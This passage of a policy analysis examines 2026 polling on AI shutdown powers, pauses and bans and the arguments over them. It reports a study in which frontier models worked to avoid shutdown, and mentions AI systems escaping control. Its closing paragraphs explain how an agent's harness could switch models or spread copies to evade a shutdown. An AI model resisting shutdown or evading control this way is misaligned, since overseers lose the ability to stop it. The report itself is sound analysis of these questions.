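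Questions about local data centres produced a similar result. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to keep new ones out of their community, compared with 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. The effect also appeared in Australia, where the Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that a balanced approach to regulation was the most popular option. When the foundation removed that option and left only minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict ones.

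So a campaigner could accurately report from the same survey that 63% of voters want a ban, or that 21% do. A figure for support means little without knowing the alternative. The off-switch statement gave no alternative, so respondents had to imagine one, and the obvious one is having no way to stop a dangerous machine, which hardly anyone wants. Only 6% disagreed with the statement, similar to the 8% who preferred no regulation to standards.

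Even the wording of the forced choices favored regulation more than the AI Policy Institute suggests. The institute describes them as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording, in which the standards option included a promise to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control, but no drawbacks.

Some of the survey's other questions included critics' arguments, such as that a policy could slow innovation or give officials too much control over private companies. Support for these policies ranged from 55%, for working with other countries on safety standards, to 71%, for mandatory safety tests before release. Opposition ranged from 13% to 26%. Because these are different policies, the gap between their support and the 86% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of leaving out critics' arguments. Still, support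 for the off switch would probably fall if its drawbacks were described. A reasonable guess is that 60% to 75% would support it after a fair description, and a hostile one could push support much lower.

### Why agreeing is easy

Acquiescence is the tendency of respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. The American sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured it in experiments collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, they randomly split a national sample into two groups. About 60% of the first group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. About 57% of the second group agreed with the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals.

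Those percentages add up to 117. If everyone had answered consistently, the total could not have exceeded 100, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with either statement. Some agree to be polite, and others have no opinion and agree because it is the quickest way to the next question. Forced choices avoid this problem because there is no statement to agree with.

If 17% of the institute's respondents would agree with anything, excluding them would lower support for the off switch only from 86% to 83% (69 of the remaining 83 people in every hundred). Acquiescence could be worse on a subject that few people have thought about, but it would have to be enormous to turn this majority into a minority. The institute could have measured acquiescence by showing half the sample the opposite statement, that the most powerful AI systems do not need a guaranteed off switch.

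Other AI polls raise the same suspicion. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, while 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advancement. A person can sincerely hold both views, but lobbyists on either side could cite the poll as majority support for their position.

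Changing a single verb can also change people's answers. In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which the pollster Elmo Roper had asked two comparable groups of Americans about public speeches against democracy. Roper asked one group whether the United States should *allow* such speeches, and 62% said no. He asked the other whether it should *forbid* them, and only 46% said yes, although the two answers mean the same thing. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1974, Americans had become more tolerant of such speeches, but the gap was still 16 points, with 44% who would not allow them and 28% who would forbid them.

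Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz suggested in 1986 that the effect comes from people who don't much care either way. They tend to say no both to allowing something and to forbidding it, since either answer sounds like taking a side. If that is right, the effect is largest where opinions are weakest, and a pollster can use it to test how firm a view is.

The institute's survey may show a trace of this. It labelled the option on data centres "Do not allow data centers", but it labelled the option on powerful AI "Ban" and described it as making something illegal. With safeguards as the alternative, 38% chose not to allow data centres and 21% chose to ban powerful AI. Most of that gap may well come from the subject, since a data centre brings noise and power lines to a particular town, but nobody can tell how much comes from the wording. "Off switch" is also a gentle phrase, familiar from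 household appliances. Fewer people would probably support "government power to close an AI service", which describes one of the laws the phrase could stand for.

### Who answers opt-in surveys

A margin of error measures the chance variation in a random sample. An opt-in panel isn't a random sample, so the institute's 4.2 points describe only part of the uncertainty. Weighting can correct the share of women or graduates, but not the ways in which people who answer surveys for small rewards differ from people of the same age and education who don't. People who spend a lot of time online, for example, might well see AI differently.

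Some panel members also click through surveys without reading the questions. This is most common, or at least most visible, among people who give their age as under 30. In a 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked members of an opt-in panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of the under-30s said yes. In 2023, Pew compared several online samples with reliable government statistics. The opt-in samples were, on average, about twice as far off as those recruited at random, and the errors were again largest for young adults.

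That makes the 74% among voters aged 18 to 34 the least reliable figure in the off-switch results. Careless respondents who always press "agree" would raise it, while those who click at random would lower it, because only about a third of their clicks would land on each of the three answers. If a fifth of the young respondents clicked at random and 84% of the rest agreed, the result would be 74%, and random clicking would explain almost all of the apparent age gap. The institute's attention checks should catch some of these people, but it is hard to know how many.

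Surveys based on random samples give a reason to take this seriously. The institute found that concern about AI rose with age, from 41% of respondents aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey of the same month, adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 50 to 64. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that a later poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, also found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. The questions differ, and young people who are likely to vote are not typical of young people, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain a reversal of the age pattern.

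Enthusiasm also differed between the two surveys. The institute found 18% of voters more excited than concerned, while Pew's figure was 9% (ThinkLabour, Weir and Cridland, 2026, *The Centre Cannot Hold*). Overall concern was similar, at 56% and 52%.

The institute reports that in 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This is reassuring about Cint Exchange as a supplier, but less so about opt-in panels, because YouGov uses one too.

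The Associated Press–NORC poll supports the headline better because it uses a panel that NORC recruits from randomly chosen addresses. About eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, so the broad wish is not limited to opt-in panels. But respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers.

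### One bill, opposite polls

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Both sides of the campaign over the bill paid for polls.

The AI Policy Institute, which favoured the bill, polled Californians about it three times that summer. In July, 59% supported it and 20% opposed it. By late August, 70% supported it and 13% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which was lobbying against the bill, commissioned a poll from David Binder Research that found 28% in support and 46% opposed.

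A gap of 31 points or more is far beyond sampling error. The descriptions of the bill explain most of it.

| | AI Policy Institute | California Chamber of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | makes companies "conduct safety tests" | creates a "new California state regulatory agency" |
| Who pays, and for what | developers are liable if their models "cause catastrophic harm" without "appropriate precautions" | "small startup companies" may pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" |
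| Who is in charge | no mention | "state bureaucrats" |
| Side effects | no mention | companies could leave, "taking investment and jobs away from California" |

The institute's wording favors the bill, because it mentions the harm the law is meant to prevent and none of the objections. The Chamber's wording is worse, because it is misleading as well as slanted. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and very few small startups can spend that much. The Chamber's pollster also gave respondents only the case against the bill, then asked for their view "given everything you've just read".

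Neither wording mentioned the shutdown requirement, so these polls are poor evidence about off switches in particular but good evidence about how firm opinions were. Voters with settled views of SB 1047 would not have moved 30 points because of a few sentences in a poll. Most of them had evidently first heard of the bill in the question, and they judged the description they were given. The same would be true today of most people asked about the AI Kill Switch Act. Supporters could describe it as a way to stop an AI system that has escaped, while opponents could say it lets the Department of Homeland Security turn off software that millions of people use at work. Both descriptions would be accurate, but they would probably get very different answers.

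### Nobody has polled the actual proposals

No published poll appears to name the AI Kill Switch Act or either version of the British proposal. The closest American poll is about the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, not switch off systems already in use. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that the polling firm Data for Progress found 68% of likely voters in favor and 25% against. That opposition is about four times the 6% who rejected an off switch in principle, which is roughly what one would expect when people are asked about a specific bill.

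Most British polling has come close to asking about an off switch without doing so. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) covers a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults in January 2025, in which 75% would prohibit AI that can break out of its environment. ControlAI campaigns for stricter regulation and backs Alex Sobel's shutdown amendment, but its published results include no question about shutting anything down. After the break-outs of summer 2026, YouGov asked Britons what rules should prevent such incidents, and those results don't include an off switch either. Making companies legally liable for damage had 64% support, stricter regulation of testing had 61%, and self-regulation by the industry had 24%.

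Pollsters have at least begun to ask about the downsides of regulation in general. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports a survey in which 79% of voters wanted companies to prove that their systems are safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025), also from Demand Progress, gives the sample as 1,700 registered voters, interviewed online. The mention of slower progress probably accounts for some of the 22-point gap, though "government oversight" is also a less attractive phrase than "safe".

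Mentioning a drawback does not always reduce support for AI regulation. In a Gallup survey that Public Citizen cites, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. In Britain, King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports a majority for close regulation of AI firms with a similar tradeoff. But slower progress is easy to accept, and many respondents may even count it as a benefit, given how many think AI is moving too fast. A shutdown would take away a tool that people currently use.

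No poll seems to have included that drawback. The closest is a survey of businesses by Proton, a Swiss software company, in which 74% of respondents worried about having access to services cut off. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* cites it while discussing European firms' fear that the US government could shut off their cloud services. Proton sells an alternative to American cloud services, so it has an interest in that fear. But its respondents were considering a switch that someone else controlled and that could cut them off, and most saw it as a threat.

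Focus groups hint at why the wish is so widespread. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripted messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) lists a company "kill switch" for use in a crisis among six policies that participants supported, whether or not they worried about an AI catastrophe. Most had not heard of the Hugging Face breach before they arrived. People who support an off switch without being frightened presumably see it as a sensible precaution with no obvious downside. Their support could easily last through a year without incidents, but it has not yet been tested against arguments about the downside.

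### A better question

A better question would describe a real power, say who holds it and when they could use it, include the main cost, and give each side's argument. One of the best objections comes from the British government. It argued that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). For the American bill, the question might read:

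Some members of Congress want to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down one of its most powerful AI systems if that system has caused deaths or escaped the company's control. People and businesses that use it would lose access, with no fixed end date. Supporters say the government needs a way to stop a dangerous system quickly. Opponents say an order would not stop copies running elsewhere, and that officials could misuse the power. A survey could ask people whether they think the government should be able to order a shutdown, companies should have to build an off switch but decide for themselves when to use it, or no new law is needed, and let them answer that they don't know enough to say.

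The pollster should use a random sample and reverse the order of the first three answers for half the respondents. The pollster could also omit the sentence about losing access for a separate random half, to measure how much that sentence changes the answers. A British version would need different details. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Sobel's amendment would let a minister turn off whole data centres as well as AI systems, and that their operators could challenge the decision in the High Court.

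To find out how firm the wish is, the pollster should then ask every AI user who chose a government shutdown whether they would still choose one that covered the system they use most and lasted a month.

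## Do people want AI slowed, paused or banned?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. Fewer want it to stop, and how many do depends on the alternative the pollster offers. A pause in development would leave ChatGPT and its rivals running, so someone could support a pause and still object to an off switch that lets the government shut down a service they use.

### Five polls in a month

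In September 2026, five polling teams asked Americans about AI development. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, described the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar to likely voters. Common Dreams reported that the firm published its results on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill. Public First, a London research company, questioned adults online for Politico, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by how people voted in 2024. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers the broadcaster's survey with YouGov. Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, interviewed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports that the Associated Press and NORC did their interviews in the same week.

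| Poll | Interviews | Who answered | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Results out 9 September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for "significant benefits" | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
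| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should happen to the pace of development | Slow it, but do not stop it |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
| AP–NORC | 24–28 September | Adults from a randomly recruited panel | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

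Pointer wrote that 70% of people under 30 think AI "should be slowed", but those people had told AP–NORC only that it was developing too fast. A person can believe that without supporting any remedy or trusting any politician who proposes one. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a better job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked what AI companies in the United States should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Another 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose, so 77% in total wanted companies to slow down or stop. Few wanted companies to keep their current pace or speed up, according to elbalad.news' *استطلاع*.

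The most popular policy in Quinnipiac's poll was making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which 86% supported and 9% opposed. The AI Policy Institute found the same level of support for an off switch, but this is a coincidence, as the two pollsters asked different people about different measures, three months apart.

Most respondents also put safety ahead of keeping the United States in the lead. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important for the United States to stay ahead. But Quinnipiac found that 69% considered it important to keep competing with China, while AP–NORC put the figure at slightly under half. The answer scales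 probably explain most of the difference, because AP–NORC counted only people who answered "extremely" or "very" important.

### Why 68% and 48% can both be right

Data for Progress asked respondents only whether they supported or opposed a pause that would end once a new regulator had rules in place. Someone who likes AI and wants more of it, under supervision, could reasonably support such a pause.

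Politico asked respondents to choose between two directions for AI. According to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), which retells Politico's article in Greek, one option was to pause development to reduce the risks, because AI is already advanced enough, and the other was to continue for the sake of further benefits. The pause option included no regulator and no date for resuming. It also required agreeing that AI is already advanced enough, so neither option suited someone who hopes AI will help to cure cancer but thinks the companies are being reckless. More than a fifth of respondents said they didn't know.

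Part of the gap comes from who answered. Data for Progress polled likely voters, who tend to have more opinions about politics than other adults. In Politico's poll, 58% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters chose the pause, 28% chose to continue and 13% didn't know. Among Donald Trump's voters, the figures were 44%, 40% and 16%. The two groups are about the same size, so roughly 51% of people who voted for either candidate wanted a pause and 34% did not. Among those with an opinion, 60% supported Politico's pause and 73% supported the bill. Most of the remaining 13-point gap probably comes from the wording.

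Quinnipiac's four options suggest that the people whose answers vary between polls are those who want AI slowed. In a group of 100 people who answered exactly as Quinnipiac's respondents did, 30 would want AI stopped, 47 would want it slowed, 19 would want it to continue at the current pace or faster, and 4 would be unsure. If they could choose only between pausing and continuing, and the 47 split into 18 for pausing, 12 for continuing and 17 undecided, the total would be 48 to 31 for a pause, as in Politico's poll. If the same 100 people were asked about the Sanders–Casar bill instead, and 38 of the 47 supported it and 6 opposed it, the total would be 68 to 25 in favor, as in the Data for Progress poll. I chose these splits to fit, and the real polls had different samples, but the example shows that the group wanting a slowdown is large enough to produce both results without anyone changing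 their mind about AI.

An older survey fits this explanation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. The survey question also included a condition for ending the pause, and support was close to the 68% for the bill.

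Support for a permanent ban is harder to judge. Data for Progress combined the temporary pause and the ban on superintelligence in one question, so voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's June survey was only temporary. None of the five September polls shows how many people would support a permanent ban by itself.

### How 63% of Americans came to see a risk of extinction

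Politico, quoted by Common Dreams, summarized its own poll as "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day." That figure combines three answers in Public First's results: 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate risk. The other 37% saw less risk or didn't know.

The 63% figure includes people who answered "moderate", the mildest of the answers counted and also the most common. Without them the figure is 37%, and a still stricter count gives 17%. All three numbers are accurate. Kommersant's *Politico* went further in its headline, telling Russian readers that 63% of Americans believe an AI apocalypse is likely.

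The 63% is a share of people, not a chance of extinction, and it cannot be converted into one because the answers have no numbers attached. If "almost certain" means a 95% chance, "significant" means 30%, "moderate" means 10%, and everybody else thinks the chance is zero, the average estimate is about 25%. If "significant" instead means 60% and "moderate" means 40%, the same answers give an average of 39%. People may not have had a probability in mind. Many would call even a 1% chance of human extinction a significant risk because the loss would be so large. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and he could truthfully have picked "significant" or "moderate".

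The people who chose "almost certain" account for about two-thirds of that 25% average. Their answers also need the most caution, because careless respondents in online surveys sometimes pick the most extreme option. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* remarked of this poll that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether the danger is real. The answers show how alarmed people are, but the public has no special knowledge of the odds.

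Many people are alarmed by that measure, though the total varies with the question. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The higher figure is unsurprising, because it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen than to call it a moderate risk. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Politico's figure more than three years later was similar, at 63%, but its question was about the destruction of humanity, which is more extreme than a threat to civilisation.

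Some people who fear extinction don't want a pause. Of the respondents, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% chose to pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose to pause. Some may have thought a pause couldn't be enforced, or feared that another country would carry on.

### Fear of machines or fear of people?

More Americans worry about what other people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. In a CBS News poll that didn't force a choice, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about misuse.

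The 52% in Quinnipiac's poll rank misuse above rogue machines, but the CBS result shows that they don't dismiss rogue machines. Many of them must be among the 73% who are concerned about human survival. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't address their main concern very well, because it is aimed mainly at systems that misbehave. If a fraudster's chatbot did exactly what he asked, the government would have little reason to use the Act.

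### Is this an American pattern?

Public First also asked adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany Politico's questions on the same three days. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with the United States in between at 48%. Support for continuing ranged from 30% to 40%. More than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and the share was nearly two-thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada. Americans differed mainly in the share who thought destruction almost certain, which was 17%, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

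In each of these countries, more adults wanted to pause AI development than to continue it. Britain was the only one where a majority wanted a pause, and 51% of a sample of about 2,000 is too close to half to be sure of that majority. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* overstated the result by telling Romanian readers that a majority of adults in these countries wanted to suspend development. In both Britain and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety.

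Other surveys show a clearer divide between English-speaking countries and continental Europe. YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* compared nine countries and found Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians consistently more negative about AI than western Europeans. In Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or didn't know. Europeans may therefore be almost as ready as Americans to pause AI, but less sure that it has already done harm.

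Attitudes to AI differ outside the West. Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it surveyed (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. However, in a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and Vietnam, just over a third placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026). No survey in Asia appears to have offered people a choice between pausing AI and continuing, so the evidence shows only that the wish for a pause extends well beyond the United States, to other rich Western countries.

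Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, has called Politico's results a classic "techno-panic". He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, and argued that fear would fade as people gained experience with it. If inexperience were the main cause, one would expect less fear in countries where more people use AI. But Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reported Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". The finding is evidence against Chilson's prediction but doesn't refute it, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, and a pattern among countries need not hold among the people within them.

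### Party, age and sex

Democrats are keener than Republicans to restrain AI, but the size of the gap varies a good deal with the question.

| Question | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | 0 points |
| Support the Sanders–Casar bill (Data for Progress) | 72% | 63% | 9 points |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 72% | 61% | 11 points |
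| Pause development (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP–NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

Rivalry with China probably explains some of the difference. The Los Angeles Times reported that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that economic growth and competition with countries like China were highly important goals of AI policy. In Politico's poll, nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Trump's voters were also more likely than Harris's to see warnings from AI company staff as a marketing ploy, although adults in all six countries tended to think the warnings were sincere.

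The parties may have moved apart during 2026. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. AP–NORC found a 22-point gap in late September. Between the two polls, Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax", and some of his supporters may have followed him. But the two pollsters used different samples and answer options, and CBS News found in mid-September that views did not closely follow party. Republicans were also already more willing than Democrats to press ahead in December 2025, when a Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters favoured careful development. If YouGov asked its question again and found a gap similar to AP–NORC's, that would be much better evidence of a split.

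Results by age are less consistent. In AP–NORC's poll, 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over thought AI was developing too fast. Fox News also found voters under 30 more inclined to go slowly than those aged 65 and over. In YouGov's June poll, however, younger adults were more likely to think the pace about right (28% of those under 45, compared with 18% of older people). CBS News found no close link with age. The age brackets differ, and YouGov's younger group includes people in their thirties and early forties, who may be more comfortable with AI than people in their twenties.

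Women are more cautious about AI than men almost everywhere pollsters have looked. Fox News found them more supportive of a slower pace, and Social Europe reported that men were more positive about AI in all nine countries it surveyed. Social Europe suggested the reason is that women suffer most from deepfakes and AI-assisted harassment, which is plausible, though the survey can't establish the cause.

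### What was in the news

The interviews took place in a month when warnings about AI were in the news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Data for Progress published its results the next day, so it had probably finished most or all of its interviews before he spoke. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Public First began its interviews for Politico a day later. By the time CBS News and Reuters/Ipsos were conducting their interviews, Trump had rejected the warnings. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

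Later events cannot have had much influence on the AP–NORC or Quinnipiac results. AP–NORC finished interviewing on 28 September, the day reports appeared that OpenAI was dropping the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Quinnipiac finished interviewing two days before Trump and technology executives signed an agreement on voluntary safety measures, although it published its poll afterwards.

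Earlier polls suggest that Americans already wanted to slow AI down before the warnings. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% gave that answer in February, close to AP–NORC's 64% in September. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, so the February share among those with a view was 75%. YouGov's overall figure was 71% in early May. The results vary too much between pollsters to reveal a small change, but they make a surge in September unlikely.

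Two pollsters repeated an earlier question. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since it began asking in March. With samples of about 1,300 people, a three-point rise could easily be due to chance.

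The September news could still have affected opinion about extinction, the subject of Coxon's warning. Politico's question has no earlier result for comparison, and the Reuters figure of 61% comes from May 2023, another period of prominent warnings about AI. If Public First repeated its question in a month with little AI news and still got 63%, the September news probably wouldn't explain the figure.

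## Why do some people welcome a shutdown power and others oppose it?

Polls show how many people want AI slowed or made stoppable, but pollsters rarely ask why. Politicians, campaigners and analysts gave their reasons at length in 2026. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what gets shut off, and when a shutdown is justified. Most disputes over a shutdown power are about one of these questions, and even people who want an off switch can disagree on all three.

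### The case for a last resort

The simplest argument for a shutdown power comes from Senator Kennedy, who says that any dangerous machine has a stop control, so a powerful AI model should have one too. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that refineries and chemical plants do use standardised systems to halt a process when hazardous conditions arise.

Those systems work because engineers know what to measure. A sensor compares pressure or temperature with a preset limit, and the plant then settles into a state its designers have checked. Nobody has an equivalent gauge for an AI system that is slipping out of control, and stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might do more damage than letting it finish. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) explains that AI systems also can't be switched off at a single point, because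 they run across many data centres with backup equipment meant to keep them running through an outage. Kennedy's comparison is therefore a good reason to build a stop control, but it gives little reason to expect one to work as well as a factory's. It also offers little support for government control, since the factory controls its own red button. This is consistent with Kennedy's bill, which leaves the decision to the company.

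Lord Clement-Jones wants the state to have the power to shut down AI systems. In a House of Lords debate on 1 September, he warned that Britain's security services and regulators have no specific, fast legal means of forcing a shutdown, according to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that he wanted a democratically accountable way to halt a runaway system as a last resort. He advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI regulation, an interest he declared in an earlier Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

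The government generally argues that it can act fast when it has to. Hersey (2026) reported in March that the AI minister saw no need to give the national AI testing body statutory powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. In committee evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness added that static rules may not suit the direction of the technology. But legislation can take months. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Clement-Jones is trying to amend, had its second reading in the Commons on 6 January 2026 and was still before Parliament in September. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in 2020, but even that would be slow during a cyber attack.

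A better reply is that ministers may already have the power. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, which lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. No government has used that part of the Act, so nobody knows whether a court would accept it as grounds for closing a data centre. Clement-Jones's complaint is consistent with this, since he said only that the government lacks a clear power.

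Emergency regulations also can't provide equipment that nobody has installed. Under Alex Sobel's amendment, printed in full in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the rules would have to make data centres that run AI install the equipment they need to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the minister, and rehearse emergencies. The strongest argument for a new law is that it would require this preparation.

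No federal law requires AI companies to be able to stop their own systems. Representative Lieu thinks this is too risky now that the industry is moving from "AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", as quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. An expert in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* calls the present arrangement an honour system. The same article cites a Berkeley study in which seven frontier models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5, worked to avoid shutdown. If models also behave this way outside tests, a company can't assume its own off switch will work.

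Even without a law, companies probably have good reason to keep a shutdown switch for their own servers, but they have less reason to use it. A shutdown immediately costs the company revenue, while much of the harm from leaving a dangerous system running falls on other people. Lieu's argument therefore supports a government power to order a shutdown at least as well as it supports a duty to build the switch.

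### Would the switch reach the system?

The Cabinet Office, the department responsible for AI safety in Britain, rejected a shutdown power on 11 September, mainly because people abroad could still develop or misuse a model blocked in the UK. In a statement quoted by LBC, the department also said companies were responsible for building safe products and promised a "long-term, science-led approach" to emerging risks. Officials did not rule out narrower measures if they were proportionate.

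Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants far tighter limits on AI than the British government does, but he shares its doubts about a national switch. If a country cuts off access to a model, he said, "You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US." According to the news site Arab48, he considers switches better than nothing but wants British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to adopt rules that would slow development.

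Whether the objection succeeds depends on where the dangerous system is running. A British order could stop a system in a British data centre, and Sobel told the Commons that Greater London is Europe's largest data-centre market. If the system is in Virginia and attacking a British power network over the internet, cutting off British customers would not stop the attack, and the minister would have to contact the US government. If the system has copied itself to machines that nobody has identified, the minister would not know where to send the order.

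Supporters of the switch argued only that a minister should be able to end an emergency in Britain, but the Cabinet Office responded as though the switch were meant to prevent misuse everywhere. The government still has reason to doubt how often the switch would help. LBC cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.1 available only to vetted American organisations, and Britain can't switch off a model that isn't running in a British data centre.

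Supporters instead see this dependence as a reason to adopt the power. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Computer Weekly that a state unable to shut down AI on its own soil is not sovereign over it. Mark Boost, chief executive of Civo, a British cloud company that sells a domestic alternative to foreign suppliers, welcomed the proposed power but called it half a solution. He said that relying on those suppliers already gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure, ITPro reported.

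The argument about borders is weaker in the United States, which hosts many of the data centres that run frontier models, but it still applies there. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason magazine that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems.

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that shutting down one company's model may not stop an AI agent. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and memory. If one company shuts down its model, the harness can switch to another company's, or to a Chinese model if no American one is available. A harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, spread over several computers. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

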